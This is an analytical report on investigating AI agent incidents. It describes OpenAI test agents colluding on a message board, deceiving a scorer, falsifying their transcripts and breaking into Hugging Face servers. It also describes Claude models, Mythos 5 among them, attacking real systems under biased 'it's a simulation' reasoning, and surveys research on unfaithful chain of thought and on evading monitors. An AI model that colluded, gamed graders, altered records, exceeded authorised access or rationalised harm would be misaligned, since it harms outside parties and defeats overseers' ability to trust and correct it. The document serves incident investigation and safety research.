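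The Hugging Face attack was much harder to reconstruct, because it involved more than a thousand agents and several companies' computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until four days later.

The two companies made the connection by matching their records. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to an outside storage account that agents had been using. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files from that account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It also said its own investigation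 had found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. So many matching details were very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are unintentionally impossible to break into in the required way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, a program called Artifactory.

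Late on 8 July, an agent left a message in the store asking for help, having concluded that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, according to METR. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the required weakness. So rather than simply submit calculated flags, they organised large projects to deceive the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not running such a check, so a calculated flag would have passed.

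On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. In the afternoon, another agent ran its own commands there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 took part altogether. By OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

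Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. The log of whatever system starts and stops these jobs would probably show the cause. If it was a routine technical fault, the timing is not significant, but if a member of staff stopped the agents deliberately, somebody at OpenAI had noticed a problem a week before the alert of 19 July.

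The other gap is the period before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the store with an empty one. OpenAI told METR that this erased the messages agents had left there since June, and METR saw only one transcript from that period. But OpenAI's report says staff preserved the old store's contents when they took it offline on 5 July. Both statements can be true if the messages disappeared from the live system but survive in a copy. An investigator with a subpoena could ask for that copy.

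### How far the transcripts could be trusted

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, METR picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

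Using this set of transcripts, an AI search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. For six more it identified the agent but not the action, and one remained unexplained. METR concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of that activity. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost recent entries when the agent's container, the sealed environment it ran in, crashed and reset.

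A sample of 100 is just about large enough to support the first of these conclusions. If the true figure were only 95%, METR would have traced 99 or more messages to their agents about four times in 100. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, and METR drew its test messages from the same board, so an agent that joined the attack without using the board could be missing from both. A larger sample would not correct this. METR did find agents sharing files elsewhere, though its scans suggested that this was a small minority of their communication.

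The fuller set of transcripts changed METR's findings as well as adding detail. METR had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a phase of some project. The additional transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They also showed that agents had succeeded in altering their own records.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a dated reply from a website, and spaced the entries between those moments evenly. Entry *k* of *n* between two known times *t*₁ and *t*₂ gets the time *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁). If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 entries later, 10:20, its tenth entry gets 10:05. The formula assumes that every entry took equally long. If the agent spent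 15 of those 20 minutes on its fifth entry, the tenth came at about 10:16.

METR measured the errors in its estimated times by hiding times it knew and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so these trials mostly tested the easier cases. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Its estimates were within seconds for the ten actions at which an agent had seen the time, and within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. That is accurate enough to order the main stages of the attack, which were hours apart, but not to tell which of two agents had an idea first if they had it at nearly the same time.

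METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had altered the record so that it misstated some of their actions. The agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, but human investigators have to rely on the same transcripts. All the cases were small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler ones and found none. It argues that if agents had learned to falsify long stretches, it would also expect to see some moderately skilled attempts. This is reasonable, but METR accepts that a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

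Agents could have altered the message board, so it had to be checked too. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but never saw one succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it, and METR had no transcripts from that day. The main protection is that the board and the transcripts overlap. To remove a message without leaving a contradiction, an agent would have had to alter the board, its own transcript and the transcript of every agent that had read the message.

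### What the agents were looking for

The early explanation for the attack was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI similarly reported that they attacked because they expected to find material that would help with their tasks, including solutions. But METR concluded that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

METR had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, so it found both in at least 86. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail and says the two motives were often hard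 to tell apart.

The order of events is better evidence for METR's view than these labels are. By 9 July, a day before they found the credentials, the agents could already calculate any flag, so they had little reason to steal flags. They still lacked a way to make a flag look legitimately obtained. Transcripts from earlier runs might have shown them how the scorer worked or given them a legitimate solution to copy. "Stealing answers" is therefore partly right if it covers worked solutions, but it leaves out the larger aim. It would also lead the company to the wrong fix, since locking up the answers would not have stopped agents that could already calculate them.

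At first, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI published only a brief update at the end of July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full 37-page report came out on 26 August, together with METR's 91-page report. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) gives the period METR covered as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all of METR's transcripts date from those days, but the agreed period began on 26 June.

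Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its servers, but only OpenAI had the records that linked each step to a particular agent and its reasoning. OpenAI's report is the best source for events outside the dates METR's report covers, while METR's gives much more detail about how the agents organised themselves. The two reports differ on some small points. For example, OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, whereas METR mentions two working ones. They may have counted the same discovery differently.

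Agreement between OpenAI's and METR's accounts is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be. METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details, and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report. The matching credentials are stronger evidence, because Hugging Face had identified and replaced two of them before OpenAI raised the matter.

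One passage in OpenAI's report bears directly on California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. But the report also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance. If both statements are true, nobody had passed the finding up to those leaders by then. Internal messages from the days after 27 June would show who knew about the board.

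### AI systems as readers of evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without the model.

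METR took a while to notice some of the model's errors. The model left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and in another analysis it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception missed the altered records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had the model review the case again, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

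METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. During the incident, agents running on the same model had worked with others on things they knew were unwanted, and METR thought reading those agents' transcripts might make the model more likely to collude with them. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, which OpenAI had good reason to refuse.

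Even a reliable search will miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff discovered that the search had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

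Finding known incidents again is a sensible test of a scan, but four incidents make a small test. A scan that detected such incidents only half the time would still find all four one time in 16. Claude may also be too ready to accept what another copy of Claude has written. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying. In that incident, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

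In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested how well models can find the cause of a failure in a log. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts applied this but-for test by reading the logs, not by re-running the systems. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Models were better at identifying the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through it one entry at a time.

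Later work has tried to improve these scores and to set harder tests. In *AgenTracer* (2025), Guibin Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on failures whose causes they knew, either because they had inserted the fault or because correcting a step and replaying the task had made it succeed. Their model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%. For *TRAIL* (2025), Darshan Deshpande and colleagues had people mark the errors in 148 agent logs. The best model scored 11% at locating and classifying those errors.

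These scores come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do much better. But the logs in these tests are far simpler than the Hugging Face records, and the agents in them were not trying to falsify anything. METR's more recent experience suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on the kind of question. GPT-5.6 Sol did well at finding which agent had written a given message, which a person can confirm by reading one entry. It did much worse at judging whether an act was deceptive, which a person can check only by reading everything that led up to the act.

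## The AI system's own explanation as evidence

After the Replit agent deleted a live database in July 2025, its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, asked it what had happened and posted its replies online. The agent admitted that it had run the command without permission, and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the data.

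The database's log could confirm the admission, and the rollback disproved the claim about recovery. The word "panicked" is harder to test. People often write it after a mistake, so a model trained on human writing could produce it regardless of what caused the deletion. The claim about recovery was not necessarily a lie, because a model may lack information about what its platform can restore and still generate a confident answer without checking. AI Investigations lists the case as having no published investigation, so the cause is still unknown.

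The site advises investigators to wait beyond the first hours after an incident before asking the agent why it acted as it did. A question typed into the live session becomes part of the text the model works from and may change what it writes next. The site suggests examining the original session, a reconstruction of it, and clean instances, which are fresh copies of the model with none of the history. The agent's replies to Lemkin were one sample, and the site tells investigators to report rates rather than single answers.

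### Reasoning written before the act

When a model writes its reasoning before it acts, there is not yet any harm to excuse. Suppose the retailer's agent wrote "the engineer said to leave the live database alone" just before deleting it. That line would be almost conclusive evidence that the instruction was still in the session's history after the history was shortened, because the agent could hardly have known of it otherwise. It would be much weaker evidence of why the agent deleted the database anyway.

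In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether models write down the real reasons for their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an honest chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. They also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let the models earn rewards without doing the work. The models exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six kinds of task they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

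Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a model cannot do a task without written reasoning, the reasoning has to contain the steps that matter. The models they tested could hide such steps from a monitor only with substantial help. An agent that works for twenty hours needs its notes, unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, so its chain of thought is probably good evidence of what it planned. But the plan will work just as well if the agent leaves out why it treated the plan as acceptable, or gives a false reason.

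The developer's training methods also affect how far an investigator can rely on this text. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a fraction of the company's training runs did this by accident. The company did not name the resulting models. Before relying on a transcript, an investigator should ask the developer whether the model was trained this way, since only the developer can answer.

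### What Claude Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings

Irregular, an outside firm, built the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each test, a model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, an unreleased research model and Claude Mythos 5 all attacked outsiders.

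Mythos 5 spent most of its session looking for a way to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public store where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

Early on, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026 and it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates. The certificates were genuine. For the rest of the session, it mostly described what it encountered as part of the exercise, including the scanners that installed its package.

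Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic reasoned that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, since it had told them they were offline. Its main evidence for this belief was that the models kept writing it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected that people needed to think more carefully about a model's beliefs when the model engages in motivated reasoning, which favours a conclusion the model has some motive to reach. Mythos 5 had such a motive, because it had to give up its plan if the internet was real.

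By 31 August, Anthropic considered it an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the situation was real. On 9 September it withdrew the July inference, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed. It now found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still describes the misconfiguration as the proximate cause. This is compatible with the new finding because the biased reasoning would have harmed nobody if the models had not had internet access.

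One test did much to undermine the July account by showing that the model could recognise evidence of a real system, though it almost never did so during the incident. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, such as web pages and error messages, one at a time to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%.

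Some of that gap has innocent causes. Anthropic asked the separate instances whether the evidence looked real, whereas nobody asked the model during the incident. The separate instances also saw each item without the context of the incident, in which Anthropic had told the model that it was offline. A model told this could reasonably mistake real evidence for simulated evidence. But this explains less as the evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test to find out where it was. The unreleased research model did run such tests and wrote at great length about whether the internet was real. It still labelled only 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, against 66% for separate instances, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

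The test is therefore strong evidence against an unbiased mistake, but it cannot show whether the model was deceiving itself or its readers. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

### Answers to questions asked afterwards

To explain its own conduct, a model needs some access to the processes that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a case where this access was missing. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

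Models do seem to have a little of this access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Its answer about intention therefore depended partly on its internal state, but altering that state made a false confession more likely. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

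Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 by cutting off the incident transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human, and collecting the model's replies. This imitates interrupting the session but leaves the original unchanged. The replies depended heavily on when the question was inserted. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the software condensed the session's history for the second time.

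An investigator who asked the model only at the moment of publication would have concluded that it sincerely thought it was in a simulation, while one who asked more than a thousand actions earlier would have concluded that it knew the risk and went ahead. The earlier answers are probably better evidence, because the model had by then written less that depended on the simulation being real. The jump after the history was condensed is consistent with this, though Anthropic did not establish what caused it.

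The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers) than when it asked an ordinary question (13%). Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But the offer of privacy may have prompted some of the admissions by hinting that there was something to confess. In another, even weaker comparison, the model acknowledged harm in 13% of answers immediately after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions.

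When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner pointed out that it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. Nothing in its surroundings had changed between the two answers, so they cannot both be honest reports of the same belief.

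Other Claude models conceded fault when pressed. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It said yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The research model also conceded at least some bias every time Anthropic described the model's one-sided treatment of the evidence and asked whether it was biased.

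Both concessions were correct, but both questions strongly suggested the answers. A model that tends to agree with its questioner would have conceded whether or not the criticism was fair. Anthropic could have tested for this by making the same accusation to a model that had weighed its evidence properly. Anthropic also found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got different answers than a pointed one did, so an investigator needs to publish the questions along with the answers.

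In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was able to compare what Mythos 5 said with what it did. AISI had been testing the model's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In August, AISI did not yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

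*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in which the researchers put the model back into a simulated copy of the situation, with added information that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it said that continuing would harm a real person, but when they let it resume the task, it continued the attack in every run they sampled with the full set of additions. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where the models had said that attacking would cause real harm.

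The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all Claude. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust its results. Even so, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about an agent by interviewing it. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a model's sensible answer in an interview may not show how it behaves during those tasks.

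Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the quality of the arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI persona because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so its presence doesn't help distinguish a human from an AI persona. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found them in every model's answers, most often in Mythos 5's. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, so this supports the finding of bias. However, the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been more likely to miss invalid arguments for that conclusion.

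### Readings of internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent, which would let an investigator check what the model says without relying on its honesty. Anthropic applied two interpretability tools to the Mythos 5 transcript.

The template lens compares a model's activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large body of text. A close match suggests that the model is representing something related to that word, even if it writes something else. Anthropic used the lens to look for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", in sentences where the model flatly described its surroundings as simulated. The lens detected them at 11.6% of positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other text.

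The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. The model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's paragraph indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing nearby that questioned the simulation. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the tool's paragraph described a real one.

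Anthropic also ran the second tool on 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the tool produced descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if such descriptions appeared across at least ten tokens (words or word fragments) in at least three of five runs of the tool.

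Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls them weak evidence. The autoencoder can confabulate, generating plausible details that are not in the activations. The lens gives scores only for single words, and a rise from 8.2% to 11.6% is small. The model was also arguing in its text that it could continue, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text rather than reveal rationalisation.

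The 19% figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The payment page was real, so a tool that picked up its features might well describe a real page even if the model had no view about whether it was simulated. An investigator would need to know how often the tool indicates reality when a model is looking at a convincing fake, and Anthropic gives no such rate. It did make a comparison of this kind for the research model. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is a better test, although ten cases are few.

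### The case for using a model's testimony

Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Interpretability results and experiments that re-run an edited transcript depend more on technical details and leave more room for interpretation. This is reasonable, but experience with a kind of evidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Anthropic had been reading chains of thought for years when it drew the wrong conclusion in July.

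A model's words can lead investigators to evidence they would otherwise miss. Anthropic's monitor for sabotage and recklessness would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it, because the harm was not obvious from its actions alone. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled the same monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. An investigator can guard against this by having one reader judge the actions before seeing the reasoning, and another read everything.

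A model's explanation is also more convincing when its behaviour fits it. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website and, when questioned, usually said it was authorised to attack. If both statements reflected what drove its behaviour, further proof that the company was real should have made no difference, while a notice forbidding access should have stopped it. Anthropic's re-runs broadly confirmed both predictions. The re-runs of Mythos 5 counted against its explanation, because strong hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote without clearly changing what it did.

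The retailer's investigator could use the agent's answer in the same way. The agent said it mistook the database for a test copy, which implies that it had seen something suggesting a test copy, such as a name or a setting. The investigator can look for that clue in the transcript. If it isn't there, the agent probably invented the explanation. If it is, the explanation is plausible, and the investigator can check whether the agent behaves differently when the clue is removed.

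Questioning a model can't reveal causes it doesn't know about. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but did identify a decision that probably contributed, which the staff who made it could describe but the model could not. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. Training for one included tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Training for the other left these tasks out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now regards removing the tasks as a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more tasks of this kind scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

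Outside investigators may be able to ask them. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident. As of early December 2026, no METR findings on any of these incidents appear to be public. In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines part of the company's August risk report. The review was based solely on that report and written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, so it does not independently test the company's account of what Mythos 5 believed.

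## Re-running the incident with one condition changed

Investigators can resample from the same point in a model's transcript as often as they like, changing one condition at a time. The model remembers nothing between runs, unlike a pilot who is put in a flight simulator after a crash. Resampling this way applies the but-for test directly and doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

The retailer's investigator would first choose a point in the transcript to start the re-runs from. Few edits will make a difference just before the delete command, because the agent's reasoning already contains the decision, but many runs started an hour earlier may never reach the database. A good compromise is to start just before the agent first mentions deleting anything. Repeating the test from other points shows how much the starting point affects the result.

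Next, the investigator lists the rival explanations and the result to expect if each is true. If the agent deleted the database because the software had dropped the engineer's instruction, restoring the instruction should make deletions rarer. If the agent confused the live database with the test copy, a clearer database name should make them rarer. If the model deletes databases readily whatever it reads, neither change will reduce deletions much.

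Each edit should change only one condition, but this is hard to do. For example, restoring an instruction as a new message also interrupts the agent, and any interruption might make it reconsider. The investigator therefore needs a third set of runs with a neutral message in the same place. Finally, the investigator runs each version many times, counts the deletions by a rule fixed in advance, and reports the rates with their margins of error.

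### The probability of necessity

Suppose the agent deletes the database in 60 of 100 runs from the original text, but in only 15 of 100 when the live database has an unmistakable name. The confusing name clearly makes deletion more likely. The retailer wants to know something narrower, which is how likely it is that this particular deletion would not have happened with a clearer name. Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. If *p*₁ is the rate of harm with the condition and *p*₀ the rate without it, then under certain assumptions

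probability of necessity = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75.

Of every 60 deletions that happen with the confusing name, about 15 would have happened anyway and the other 45 depended on the name. If the real deletion is typical of that group, the chance that it depended on the name is about 45 in 60.

This calculation assumes that the two sets of runs differ only in the name, and that the re-runs have the same chances of harm as the original session. It also assumes that the confusing name never prevents a deletion. If it sometimes did, for example by making the agent stop to check, some of the 15 deletions with the clear name would not have happened with the confusing one. More than 45 of the 60 would then have needed the confusing name, so 0.75 is a minimum, and the true figure here could be as high as 1.

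More runs give a more precise estimate of the probability of necessity. With 100 runs of each version, a standard 95% interval is about 0.59 to 0.85. With 20 runs of each and the same rates, it is 0.25 to 0.92, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability of necessity exceeds one half when the condition more than doubles the rate of harm.

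These probabilities can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. If restoring the lost instruction cuts deletions from 60 to 4 in 100, the loss of the instruction has a probability of necessity of 0.93. The sum of this and the 0.75 for the name is more than 1 because many of the deletions needed both conditions. The software firm therefore can't use the figure for the name to argue that only a quarter of the fault is its own.

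### Re-running the Claude incidents

Anthropic used this method on its own models' attacks. It wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated. It restarted the transcript at action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. At each point, it added signs of either a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or a fake one, and let the model continue for five turns.

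At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs with signs of a real system, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with these signs, similar to the rate with no edit or with signs of a fake system. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, and the edits again had no clear effect.

Saying that a target "might" be real leaves room for doubt, so Anthropic also tried adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It seems to have needed proof that its target was real before it would stop. That fits recklessness better than an honest mistake, because the model should have stopped unless it had proof that the target was simulated.

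The original prompts never stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task, the effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

| Position of the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
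| No reminder | 0% |

These re-runs did not test whether a sentence about scope in the original prompt would have prevented the attack. A rule there might last longer than a passing message, but the reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns, and the model published the package about 1,400 actions into its session, so the rule might have faded by then too. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity leads it to continue what it is doing, and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

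The research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted the model at that moment and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when a fictitious name replaced the real one, so the real name was necessary for the model to stop there, but seldom enough.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if a model that has decided to continue once tends to keep making the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

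The company also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning before letting it continue. The model always stood down after a sentence stating that the situation was real, and never after one stating that the internet was simulated. It stood down in 14% of runs after a neutral sentence, compared with 5.5% when nothing was inserted. That difference may be chance, but it may also be an effect of inserting any text, so an investigator needs to test a neutral sentence too.

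Another edit showed that the design of the exercise was one cause. The research model began exploring the internet after its assigned target had shut down. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model ended the task in every run within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When the runs started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of them. This attack probably would not have happened if the model had known from the start that it was allowed to give up.

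Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. It took some action against the real company's website in about 69% of unedited runs, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading without changing anything. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero. The formula gives the lack of a banner a probability of necessity of about 0.67. Nobody would blame the company for not having one, since websites don't normally need to forbid break-ins.

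### Whole scenarios and the search through training

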